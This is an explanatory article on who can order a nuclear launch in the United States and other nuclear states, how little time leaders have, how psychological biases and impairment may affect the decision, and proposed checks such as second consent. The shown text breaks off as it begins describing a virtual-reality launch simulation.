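# Human irrationality in nuclear launch decisions and whether AI errors add to the risk

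## Who can order a nuclear launch and how long they have

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and in most of them one person or a very small group decides whether to launch. Those deciding may have only a few minutes, may know only what sensors and briefers report, and cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch. Historians, psychologists and political scientists have studied for decades how people reason in that position. Artificial intelligence adds a second concern because software can help armed forces sort sensor data and summarise intelligence, but language models, the programs behind chatbots, can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact.

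Both worries concern one part of nuclear command and control, the system of people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide on a launch and carry it out. The American system is the best documented, so most of what follows is about the US president.

### Sole authority in the United States

The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, a rule known as sole authority. The rule began as a restraint on the military, and in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists traces it to the last days of the Second World War. In July 1945, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff, not President Truman, approved the written order for the atomic bombing of Japan. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's part as "a decision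 not to upset the existing plans". On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote on a memo about a third bomb that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. The same day, Truman told his cabinet that the atomic bombing would stop.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then moved the weapons from the army to a civilian commission and let the president decide when the armed forces would receive any. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, the secretary of defense pressed for military custody. Truman refused because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. The bombs of that time had no locks to prevent unauthorized use.

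Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, asked that May for a study of atomic warfare and raised the question of who in the government could authorise it, according to The President and the Bomb's page on *NSC-30*. The National Security Council set the formal rule in September in NSC-30, a paper titled *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*. The council avoided any commitment that would deny the country the use of atomic weapons in a war, and it left the decision to use them to the president, "when he considers such decision to be required".

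Over the next decade the reason for the rule changed. In the late 1940s the American bomber force expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war; by 1957 it needed two hours. President Eisenhower worried that a Soviet attack might outrun any message from Washington, so he gave some commanders permission in advance. In 1956 he allowed air defence units to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory, and in 1959 he let certain commanders answer a major attack if they had no time or no means to reach him. Standing orders in force until 1968 went further and provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson revised those orders after all his advisers urged him to. The last formal delegation of this kind seems to have ended in 1992. Truman had wanted sole authority in order to prevent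 use, but by then better sensors and communications had made it possible to reach the president within minutes, and the argument for sole authority rested on speed.

The legal basis for sole authority is less settled than the practice. Knight-Boyle calls it largely a policy tradition, which lawyers usually support by citing the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. The Congressional Research Service, in *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), treats the authority as inherent in that role. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) reaffirmed that the president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment". That report summarised classified guidance that President Biden had reportedly issued in April 2024, as Mount and Kristensen (2024) note in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear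 Decisions to Trump*. Two years later, the Pentagon was drafting a successor. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Drafting New Nuclear Strategy To Expand Options for Tactical Nuclear Weapons Use*, relayed an NBC News report that the Pentagon wanted to give the president more ways to use smaller nuclear weapons in a regional war.

### From detection to launch

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a Princeton researcher and co-founded the disarmament group Global Zero, wrote the fullest public timetable of a launch decision. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes a hypothetical Russian missile attack, counting in minutes from when the missiles launch.

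At about minute one, infrared satellites detect the rockets' hot exhaust. The data go at once to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command; to Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces; and to a command centre in the Pentagon. By minute four the warning teams must state their confidence that a nuclear attack is coming: none, medium or high. If it is medium or high, officers telephone the president between minutes four and nine and connect whichever advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command then takes about a minute to describe the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, chiefly how many Russian civilians each response would kill, and recommends a response. From about minute ten, ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight and give the warning teams a second kind of evidence. The president deliberates until about minute 17.

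General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff planner, described a somewhat more orderly process to Knight-Boyle. They said the conference starts with lower-ranking officials and adds more senior ones, with the president joining last unless the attack is massive and no crisis preceded it. They also distinguished the emergency conference, where officials work out what is happening, from the decision conference, which begins once the president wants to discuss strikes.

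By then other people have already written the choice set, the list of options in front of the person who decides. The work takes years. The president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve, civilian and military officials turn it into targets and plans, and lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. A short version travels with the president in the "football", a briefcase that a military aide carries. Jimmy Carter complained that the original was too dense to use in a hurry, and officials cut it down so far that a former aide to Bill Clinton likened it to a diner's breakfast menu. The president may also order nothing and wait, or ask for a new plan. Planners at Strategic Command can put together a small strike fairly quickly, but a large one with new objectives would take longer than a crisis allows. (Even the contents of the briefcase are in dispute. Knight-Boyle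 lists secure communications equipment among them; Blair wrote elsewhere that it holds plans and options but no such equipment.)

After the president picks an option, the Pentagon command centre asks for a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code confirms that the speaker is the president but doesn't unlock the weapons. The command centre then writes the launch order, a message of about 150 characters that contains the chosen plan, the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons and another code that crews compare with one in their safes. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

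Land-based missiles are grouped in squadrons of fifty, and five two-officer crews control each squadron. When both officers in a crew turn their keys together, it counts as one vote, and two votes launch the squadron's missiles. In Blair's timetable, the order goes out between minutes 18 and 20, the crews finish their checks by minute 22, and the missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes. Russian warheads begin to explode on US soil between minutes 27 and 30, and American submarines start firing at about minute 35.

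### Who can advise, refuse or veto

According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress to order a nuclear launch, and neither can overrule the order. The secretary of defense does not have to confirm it either, though many people assume so. Blair (2018) explains in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the secretary may only advise, and only if the president asks. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was part of the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. Lawmakers have introduced bills to require a second consent for some launches, without success so far.

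The president may also have to decide without key advisers. Blair reports that missile launches by North Korea and others set off real emergency conferences in the decade before 2018, and that in these and in exercises, key advisers often weren't notified in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone on the line with the head of Strategic Command.

Military law requires officers to obey legal orders and refuse illegal ones. In 2017 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said he would respond to an illegal order by offering the president alternatives (Insinna, 2017, *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*). Kehler told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexpected order would ask what was going on, bring in other officials and ultimately refuse if the order was illegal. He could not imagine an officer simply going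 along with such an order, though he granted it was theoretically possible. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

The generals' promise to resist illegal orders did not reassure Blair. He pointed out that the Pentagon sends a launch order straight to the crews and that senior commanders receive it only when the crews do, so any attempt to cancel it would almost certainly come too late. The promise also didn't cover legal orders, which can still be catastrophic mistakes, and military lawyers have already approved the prepared plans.

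These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kehler is describing the conversation before the order goes out and Blair the minutes after. Anyone who objects has to do so on the call. The crews, underground or at sea, don't know why an order has come and can check only that it is genuine. Three of a squadron's five crews could refuse and its missiles would still be launched. The human check on a president is therefore a handful of senior officers, and it works best when they have time to ask questions, but in an apparent attack they would have very little.

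### How many minutes the president gets

A missile from Russia reaches the United States in around 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take only half as long. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles from submarines might give no warning at all. The president has only part of the flight time to decide, and Blair's timetable can be used to calculate how much is left.

The president has about seven minutes to decide whether to launch the land-based missiles before the first warheads land at minute 27. Detection, assessment, the telephone call and the briefing take up the first ten minutes. The president must then decide by about minute 17, because the Pentagon needs roughly three minutes to verify the president's identity and to write and send the order, the crews need about two to check it, and the missiles need up to five to get clear. For much of the time available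 for the decision, the radars are still confirming whether the attack is real.

Other published estimates range from two to twelve minutes. Lewis estimates in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that the president would have "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. Blair wrote in 2018 that the president would have six minutes or less, after a briefing that might last 30 seconds in some dangerous situations. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who estimate less than ten minutes. A 2012 Global Zero commission gave the highest figure, "at most twelve minutes", which Brown and Lewis quote in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* (around 2013).

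Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, helped present both the lowest and the highest estimates, which suggests that the spread comes more from what each estimate counts than from disagreement about missiles. His two or three minutes cover only the weighing of options, after officials have established that an attack is under way and ruled out a false alarm. The Congressional Research Service's ten minutes also include taking in the information and reviewing the options. Authors may also differ on how soon the president comes to the telephone and how late a missile can safely leave its silo. These estimates are reconstructions, since no president has faced such an attack and the detailed procedures are secret. Ronald Reagan, who had received the briefings, wrote in his memoirs of having six minutes and wondered how anyone could apply reason in that time.

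A submarine attack would leave even less time. With a 15-minute flight, the first warheads would land while the president was still deliberating under Blair's schedule. Officials would have to shorten the assessment, the briefing or the deliberation, or give up on firing before impact.

### Launching on warning, after impact, or first

All these estimates assume launch on warning, which means firing in response to sensor reports of an incoming attack, before any warhead has exploded. American officials usually say "launch under attack". Lewis uses that phrase to mean much the same thing, but other definitions allow for a few explosions first. The argument for launching quickly is that silos are in fixed places an enemy can target, and that the command system, including the president, might not be able to function after the first strikes.

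Retaliation after impact has no such deadline. Submarines at sea can survive an attack on US territory, and Blair thought they could wait months for instructions. The explainer *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* concludes that deterrence no longer needs a quick launch of land-based missiles, because most US weapons are on submarines. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the prompt launch option reply that a president who has it can still wait, and that advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. They argue that having both choices strengthens deterrence.

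The Department of Defense stated in 2024 that the United States can launch during an attack but does not depend on doing so, and that reducing the pressure to do so remains a priority. Blair's evidence suggests that in practice the president would be pushed to launch. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that planners had built a process that drove the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". The military calls this pressure "jamming" the president, and Blair found that exercises still featured it after President Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning. The two positions can both be accurate, because a policy can permit delay while the rehearsals, the checklists and the vulnerability of the silos all favour speed. At minute ten, a president and a general would have the rehearsals in mind rather than the policy.

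The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The political scientist Peter Feaver separates cases in which the military wakes up the president from those in which the president wakes up the military. In the second kind, there is no deadline, and the president could consult for days before ordering a first strike. But the procedure, codes and crews are the same as for a response to an attack, and the president doesn't have to use the extra time. Land-based missiles could be in the air within about five minutes of an order. If leaders become convinced that an enemy is about to strike, the time to decide on first use can also shrink to minutes. Weaver thought it very unlikely that a president could start a nuclear war on an ordinary day. He was more worried about erratic behaviour in the middle of a war, against which he saw little protection.

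### Other nuclear-armed states

Much less is publicly known about launch authority in other countries. In *NC3 Decision Making* (2019), the historian Alex Wellerstein considered all nine nuclear-armed states when he asked how concentrated this authority should be. Their formal arrangements differ a good deal.

Russia's published doctrine gives its president the decision to use nuclear weapons. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have briefcases connected to the command network, and outside analysts disagree on whether a valid order needs one of them. The time pressure is similar to that in the United States, as Blair (2007) described both countries' command and warning systems as geared to launch on warning. China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, which Xi Jinping chairs. It is not publicly known whether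 Xi could order a launch without the commission or the party leadership.

As in the United States, one elected leader decides whether to launch in Britain (the prime minister) and in France (the president). Neither country has land-based missiles that it would have to launch quickly to save them from a first strike. Britain keeps a submarine at sea at all times, and every new prime minister writes sealed instructions for its commander in case an attack destroys the government. We can only guess how a senior officer in either country would respond to an order that seemed mad or illegal.

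India and Pakistan have assigned the decision to committees. India's government announced in 2003 that only the Political Council of its Nuclear Command Authority, led by the prime minister, could authorise nuclear use. Pakistan's National Command Authority includes ministers and service chiefs and is also led by the prime minister, but most observers assume that the army would have the most influence. A missile would take only several minutes to travel between the two countries, and outsiders don't know whether either committee could meet in that time. North Korea passed a law in 2022 that places its weapons under Kim Jong Un's sole command and requires an automatic strike if an attack endangers that command. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and publishes nothing about who controls them.

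### Two meanings of "nuclear alert"

Writers on all these countries use "nuclear alert" to mean two things, either of which can happen without the other. One is an increase in readiness, when a state sends more submarines to sea, loads its bombers or otherwise shortens the time its forces need to fire. The other is a warning from sensors or officers that an attack may be under way.

The United States always keeps its land-based missiles on what it calls day-to-day alert and part of its submarine force at sea. Its bombers came off day-to-day alert in 1991. Critics call the posture "hair-trigger". Strategic Command rejects the phrase, saying it leaves out the safeguards and deliberate steps between a ready missile and a launch.

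The two kinds of alert affect each other, and not always in the same direction. Weaver argues that raising readiness in a crisis takes pressure off the president, because losing the silos would matter less with more submarines at sea and bombers ready to take off. Knight-Boyle accepts the logic but adds that an adversary may mistake these preparations for the first steps of an attack. Officers are also more likely to pass a doubtful warning up to the president when the country is already in a crisis. A false alarm would then reach a president who had spent days expecting an attack.

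## What counts as irrational in a launch decision

A president who launched on a false alarm might have reasoned well from what the briefers reported. The launch would be a catastrophic mistake, but whether it would also be irrational depends on what one expects of a rational leader. Deterrence theorists have a definite answer, which psychologists have criticized for decades.

### The rational-actor assumption

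Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a punishment that outweighs anything the attacker could gain. Strategists who rely on it usually assume a rational actor. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic et al., 2026) describes this actor as a leader with clear information and stable preferences who sees that the costs of attacking exceed the benefits and so does not attack.

Suppose a leader values the gain from an attack at G and the loss from retaliation at L, and thinks the chance of retaliation is p. The leader holds back if p × L is greater than G. If L is the loss of the country's cities and is a thousand times as large as G, any chance of retaliation above one in a thousand is enough to deter the attack. Deterrence can therefore work even when the leader thinks retaliation is unlikely. But the leader must have a roughly correct idea of all three quantities, value the gain and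 loss consistently over time, and weigh the expected loss against the gain before acting.

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, doubted that people decide like this. In his account, called bounded rationality, people have limited time, information and mental capacity, so they use shortcuts and often settle for the first option that seems good enough. A president with seven minutes to choose from a short list of strikes is a clear example. Simon thought a good shortcut was sensible when full calculation was impossible. Problems arise when people apply a habit that works in ordinary life to a situation it doesn't suit.

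In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis drew on psychology to argue that leaders fit new evidence to what they already believe, and that they see an adversary's moves as more planned and hostile than those moves really are. Jervis did not call all of this irrational, because nobody can interpret ambiguous evidence without some prior belief. An officer who dismisses a lone radar signal in peacetime but takes an identical one seriously in a crisis is reasoning as a good statistician would, because an attack is more likely in a crisis. The error is to hold a prior belief so firmly that no evidence could change it.

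Rose McDermott, a political scientist at Brown University, is more sceptical of the assumption. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026), she grants that it may be right about most leaders most of the time, but warns that a single exception could be enough to start a nuclear war. She worries most about personalist leaders, who rule with few institutional checks and choose their advisers for loyalty, because nobody around them is likely to point out a mistake.

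### Five different failures

People call at least five things irrational in a launch decision, and better information would help with some far more than with others.

A leader can reason soundly from false information. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to text a retraction, as Knight-Boyle recounts. Residents who ran for shelter behaved sensibly. A president who launched on an equally convincing report could be just as reasonable, but would kill millions of people. Correct information would be enough to prevent this failure if it arrived in time.

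A leader with a predictable bias may have the right facts but give them the wrong weight. According to McDermott, Vladimir Putin expected his 2022 invasion of Ukraine to last three days. American officials also underestimated the Ukrainians, so the mistake was not limited to a ruler surrounded by flatterers. Better information helps only if the leader is willing to hear it. Jimmy Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, opposed the planned 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. Carter became so frustrated that he held the decisive meetings when he knew Vance could not attend.

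Illness, alcohol, drugs or exhaustion can leave a leader unable to use even perfect information. One evening in October 1973, during a war in the Middle East, Henry Kissinger judged President Nixon too drunk to take a call from the British prime minister. A clearer briefing on the war would not have made Nixon fit to decide, so either someone else had to decide or the decision had to wait until morning.

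A sober and well-informed leader may still choose out of panic or revenge. In *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* (2026), Post, Slovic and McDermott imagine an adversary who attacks the United States to force it to accept demands. Earlier research had found that angry people estimate risks as lower and take more of them, while frightened people do the opposite. In a military sample, 89 per cent expected to feel high levels of anger in this scenario, and 29 per cent expected high levels of fear. They were predicting their feelings about an imagined attack, so the figures are weak evidence of what officers would do in a real one. Fear would not always produce restraint either, since a frightened president who expected to lose the missile silos within minutes could see firing as the cautious choice. New facts might calm such a president, but time and other people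 in the room would probably help more.

The last failure is cruelty that is consistent with the leader's own aims. McDermott asks whether the threat of retaliation would deter a narcissistic leader who had a painful terminal illness and was content for everyone else to die too. The rational-actor model doesn't exclude such a leader, who could have accurate information and stable preferences and do the arithmetic correctly, but for whom L would be small. Most perpetrators also wouldn't think of themselves as cruel. Slovic and colleagues use Alan Fiske and Tage Rai's term "virtuous violence" for harm that people do because they believe it is morally right.

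More information can matter when the case for a terrible act depends on a factual claim, though it can't change a leader's aims. Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff planner, gave Knight-Boyle the example of a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians and save 170 million Americans. He considered it proportionate, and therefore lawful, if someone could demonstrate that it would save those Americans. If the estimate were wrong, a president who ordered the strike would kill 7 million people by reasoning soundly from false information.

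### The biases that researchers cite most

McDermott defines overconfidence as being more confident than accurate. A student who expects a perfect score and gets 90 per cent is overconfident. If the leaders of two hostile states each think they would win a war, at least one of them is wrong. People correct overconfidence through frequent practice and quick feedback, which is why weather forecasters are good at predicting rain a day or two ahead. But leaders have almost no record of nuclear crises to learn from. An overconfident attacker might assume that a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's weapons, and so underestimate both p and L.

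The illusion of validity is the tendency to trust a prediction too much because the evidence for it forms a coherent story. For instance, employers keep relying on their impressions from job interviews, although research has long shown that these predict performance poorly. McDermott also cites an experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, in which people judged a nuclear war that grew out of a conflict between the Soviet Union and NATO to be more likely than a nuclear war from any cause. This is impossible, because a war from any cause includes a war from that conflict, but the story made the narrower event feel more probable. A false warning that happened to fit the week's news would seem more believable for the same reason.

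The prominence effect comes from people's need to justify their choices to themselves and others. One value is so easy to defend that it outweighs the rest, and for a national leader it is usually the safety of the country's own citizens. Almost any amount of violence abroad can then seem justified as a way to protect them. McDermott warns that leaders can lose sight of how quickly punishing an enemy could lead to their own country's destruction.

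The two remaining biases concern feelings. People who use the affect heuristic judge risks and benefits by their immediate emotional reaction. Psychic numbing means this reaction doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so 2 million deaths don't feel twenty times worse than 100,000. Post, Slovic and McDermott illustrate psychic numbing with a president who must kill one innocent person in the room before receiving the launch codes. That killing would feel far more real than the deaths of millions abroad, although the victims are equally blameless.

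Overconfidence is easier to identify as an error than the prominence effect or psychic numbing, because researchers can check a forecast against what happened. No experiment can establish how much a president should value foreign lives compared with those of citizens, but experiments can show that people contradict themselves. Someone who accepts a strike when it appears next to a bloodier one, but rejects it when it stands alone, does not have the stable preferences that the rational-actor model requires.

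McDermott does not think people could or should rid themselves of these tendencies. Fast, emotional judgement saves effort and usually works. Overconfidence can also help, because a leader who sincerely expects to win attracts allies and bluffs well. But useful tendencies can become harmful when circumstances change, as a taste for sugar did once food became plentiful. She recommends that leaders be required to answer a checklist of questions before authorising a launch, including which values are most at stake and what else might explain the evidence. She points to hospitals, where checklists have saved many lives. However, hospital staff use their checklists every day, while a president would use a launch checklist once, if ever, so its value would depend on rehearsal.

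### Two puzzles in deterrence

If deterrence failed and an enemy's missiles destroyed a country's cities, firing back would not undo the damage and would kill millions of people who had no say in the attack. A leader who weighed only future costs and benefits might well decide against it. But if the enemy had been sure of that beforehand, the threat of retaliation would have been worthless. Deterrence therefore seems to require a rational attacker to face a victim who is not quite rational.

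McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, use the psychology of revenge to explain why a threat of pointless retaliation is believable. People expect to enjoy striking back, and the expected pleasure distorts how they weigh the costs. Everyone knows this about everyone else, so the threat is credible. McDermott and her colleagues distinguish revenge from colder, proportionate tit-for-tat. They think the desire for revenge evolved because it deterred attackers, even though a vengeful person isn't thinking about deterrence.

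Their evidence includes retaliation among chimpanzees and bonobos and research on the pleasure of revenge. It strongly supports the claim that the desire for revenge is nearly universal, but gives weaker support to the claim that a president would act on it by killing a foreign population. The threat may not depend so heavily on psychology anyway. When the possible loss is this large, even a small chance of retaliation should deter an attacker who weighs the expected loss.

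A government can also make retaliation more credible by leaving itself less choice. The economist Thomas Schelling, a founder of deterrence theory, recognized that a threat is stronger when retaliation is automatic. The film *Dr. Strangelove* shows an extreme case, a machine that destroys the world after any attack. It deters nobody because its builders have not yet told the enemy that it exists. Governments limit their choice less drastically when they station a few soldiers in an allied country. The soldiers could not stop an invasion, but their deaths would make their government want to fight.

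Both solutions are dangerous in a false alarm, because a president eager for revenge, or officers trained to retaliate without hesitation, would respond to a convincing error as they would to a real attack.

A leader may also gain by seeming irrational. Schelling called this the rationality of irrationality, because an opponent who thinks you can't weigh consequences will not count on you to back down. Nixon had a cruder version, the "Madman theory", which McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi say he explained to his chief of staff, Bob Haldeman. He wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicted that their leader, Ho Chi Minh, would be in Paris within two days "begging for peace", but the plan does not appear to have worked.

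In October 1969, Nixon went beyond talk and secretly ordered nuclear forces to raise their readiness. According to a press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016), his secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, made excuses about exercises and readiness and hoped the president would forget. Nixon did not forget, and the operation, code-named Giant Lance, went ahead. The political scientist Scott Sagan later found that a B-52 bomber carrying thermonuclear weapons came dangerously close to an accident during the operation.

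Pretending to be mad can be rational, but it works only on people who can't tell it's a pretence. Those people include the leader's own officers, who would have to decide whether a strange order was part of the act. An adversary who believed the act would have more reason to expect a first strike, and so would be more likely to mistake an ambiguous radar signal for one.

### The record on impaired presidents

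The best evidence about an impaired president is the State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation*. In it, Brent Scowcroft, the deputy national security adviser, tells Kissinger that the British prime minister wants to speak to Nixon within half an hour about the Middle East. Kissinger asks whether they can refuse, because "when I talked to the President he was loaded". They agree to say that Nixon will be available in the morning. The Independent dates the call to the evening of 11 October 1973. Half an hour earlier, Nixon had apparently confused Syria with Egypt on the telephone, according to Haaretz's *When a Loaded Nixon Confused Syria and Egypt During Yom Kippur War* (2019). Vice President Spiro Agnew had resigned the day before and had no successor yet.

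The transcript records Kissinger's opinion, not a medical finding, and nobody in it mentions nuclear weapons. But it shows that the people around Nixon coped by putting off a prime minister and, in the same conversation, settling how many fighter aircraft to promise the Israeli ambassador. They could not have taken over a nuclear decision in the same way, because only Nixon had the authority to make it.

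The evidence for other stories about Nixon is weaker. In the summer of 1974, he reportedly told two members of Congress that he could pick up the telephone "and in 25 minutes, millions of people will be dead". The Atlantic's *The President's Weapon* (2025) names one of them, Charles Rose, as the source of the quotation and says Nixon probably meant to convey the burden of his office rather than to make a threat. In another version, Nixon was at a White House dinner party and the number was 70 million. He may well have said something like this, but the exact words are uncertain.

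The most famous story is that Nixon's last secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, told the military in 1974 to check any nuclear order from the president with him or Kissinger. Knight-Boyle and many others repeat it as fact. Stanley Kutler, a historian of Watergate, rejected it in History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*. He found no document or official to support it and traced it to Schlesinger himself. The messages that commanders received as Nixon left office urged vigilance and pledged loyalty to the new president, Gerald Ford. A newspaper account from that period, summarised in Time, reported a different concern, which a Pentagon official described as hypothetical: Schlesinger had worried that Nixon or an aide might call on military units to block the constitutional process. A spoken instruction might have left no archival record, so Kutler's search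 doesn't prove that Schlesinger never gave one, and the story is best treated as unconfirmed.

Even less evidence connects Reagan's or Kennedy's health with a nuclear decision. Reagan's doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease five years after he left office, which does not establish that he was impaired as president. After a gunman shot him in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the code card in them, and the FBI recovered the card from the rubbish. The loss was a failure of procedure rather than judgement. Knight-Boyle lists both men among presidents whose reliability people have questioned. Kennedy took strong pain medication, but she cites no nuclear decision that it affected. She also reports a rumour that Carter sent his codes to the dry cleaner in a suit pocket.

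The wider record is more reassuring. Elizabeth Kos examined each president's experience of nuclear command in *A Sobering Duty*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Kos reports that most presidents were horrified by the war plans they inherited and that, though many made nuclear threats, they tried to avoid using nuclear weapons. They consulted their advisers but did not always take their advice. This is evidence of restraint, but it comes from a small number of people, none of whom ever had to respond to a confirmed attack.

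### Major Hering's question

In 1973, while Nixon was struggling with Watergate, Air Force Major Harold Hering was training to launch nuclear missiles. He asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president", according to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?* He had assumed that some check prevented one man from launching on a whim.

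Hering was not a pacifist, and he had flown rescue helicopters under fire in Vietnam. He was expecting a promotion when the Air Force removed him from the course, according to Ron Rosenbaum's Slate article *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011). Hering told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders, so he had to be able to recognise one. The Air Force replied that this was beyond his "need to know". He answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". After two years of appeals he had to leave the service, and he became a long-distance lorry driver. Decades later he told Rosenbaum that he had felt ashamed for years but would ask the question again.

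The Air Force treated Hering harshly, but it had a reason for refusing to answer. If crews debated each order, an enemy might doubt that they would fire, which would weaken deterrence. Hering's supporters could reply that an officer who must refuse illegal orders needs some way to identify them. Both arguments are sound, but a crew in an underground control centre cannot satisfy both, because the codes confirm only that an order is genuine. Any check on the president's judgement would have to come before the order reaches the crew. Bruce Blair told Rosenbaum that nobody had yet found an answer to Hering's question.

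### Second consent and limits on first use

Senior officers have sometimes tried to improvise such a check. Knight-Boyle recounts that around the end of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if an order came. They had no legal obligation to obey him over the president. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, consider safeguards that depend on military disobedience unreliable and constitutionally dangerous, and would rather write the check into the rules.

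Under their proposal, the secretary of defense would certify that an order was valid and the attorney general that it was legal, except during an enemy attack. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in 2025 would require the secretary to certify any first-strike order to Congress. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would go further and require Congress to approve a first strike, arguing that it is plainly an act of war. Slovic and colleagues also want to stop leaving the decision to one person. They would require time for dissent and always include non-nuclear options among the choices.

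A CSIS brief describes the concern that limits on the president's authority could slow the response to an imminent attack and make enemies and allies doubt American promises. Knight-Boyle also raises practical difficulties. The second official might be dead, out of reach, or in disagreement with the president, leaving the country unable to respond. A veto for the secretary of defense would be hard to reconcile with the constitution because the secretary is unelected, and the secretary might never use it against the president who appointed them. Congress and the Pentagon would also have to settle what counts as a first strike or an enemy attack, possibly in the middle of a war.

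These objections are strongest when missiles are in the air. Requiring a second consent to retaliate would use up some of the few minutes available, and an enemy could be tempted to strike if it expected a deadlock. Some reformers therefore want to slow launches down instead. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and the policy analyst Tom Collina want to take land-based missiles off alert so that nobody can fire them within minutes. Weaver replied to Knight-Boyle that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after a shutdown. He also feared that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that the winner might be tempted to shoot first.

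Another idea is to let the president order retaliation during an attack but have the military carry it out later. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, expects the military to resist this because of its effect on deterrence and allies. She considers limits on a first strike more feasible than changes to retaliation, although few members of Congress have so far supported bills to set such limits.

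Daniel Post, one of Slovic's co-authors and a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, told NTI in *The Human Biases Behind Nuclear Decisions* that he sees "little benefit" in sole authority when a decision is not time-critical. At a minimum, he would require the president to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council before using nuclear weapons on the president's own initiative. Consultation is a weaker check than requiring a second person's consent, since the president could listen to everyone and still go ahead. But it would give a drunk or angry president time to sober up or calm down, and it would bring in people who might notice a mistake.

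Post's distinction answers most of the objection about speed, because a president who starts the conversation usually has hours or days. A harder problem is that some allies rely on an American promise to use nuclear weapons against an enemy who inflicts extreme damage by non-nuclear means, and a slower procedure could make that promise less believable. It is hard to say by how much, because allies already can't be certain that a president acting alone would keep it.

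Any such rule is difficult to apply when a president believes that an enemy is about to attack. A strike at that point would be a first use, but the president would call it urgent, so a rule with an exception for urgency would not apply. If the belief came from false intelligence, even requiring a second official's consent might not help, because that official would probably have read the same report.

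## What experiments and wargames show about the choice to launch

Even if the president and a second official had read the same false report, either might still refuse to launch. Researchers study that choice by putting other people in the president's place in simulations, surveys and wargames. In a wargame, teams act out a crisis and decide what their country should do.

Some of these studies concern an attack warning, with missiles apparently in the air and minutes to respond. Others concern a war already under way, in which the president has days to think and no enemy has used a nuclear weapon. A person who would never start a nuclear war might still launch hastily when warned of an attack, so a study of one situation is weak evidence about the other.

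### A simulated attack warning

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University in Washington, and Moritz Kütt, a peace researcher in Hamburg, built the closest imitation of an attack warning, a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit. They named it after the card with the president's codes and designed it with Global Zero and Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

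The participant puts on a virtual-reality headset, plays the president and soon hears an alarm. D'Agostino (2022) describes in *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* how an officer leads the president to a secure facility where a digital clock counts down from 15 minutes. Strategic Command reports incoming missiles and asks for a decision before the time runs out. The president can choose from three strikes, which would kill between 5 million and 45 million people, according to The Guardian's *'15 minutes to save the world'*. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, Riles says the decision itself gets seven minutes, the same as in Blair's timetable.

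Between September and December 2021, Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two "controlled observations" with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. They interviewed the participants afterwards.

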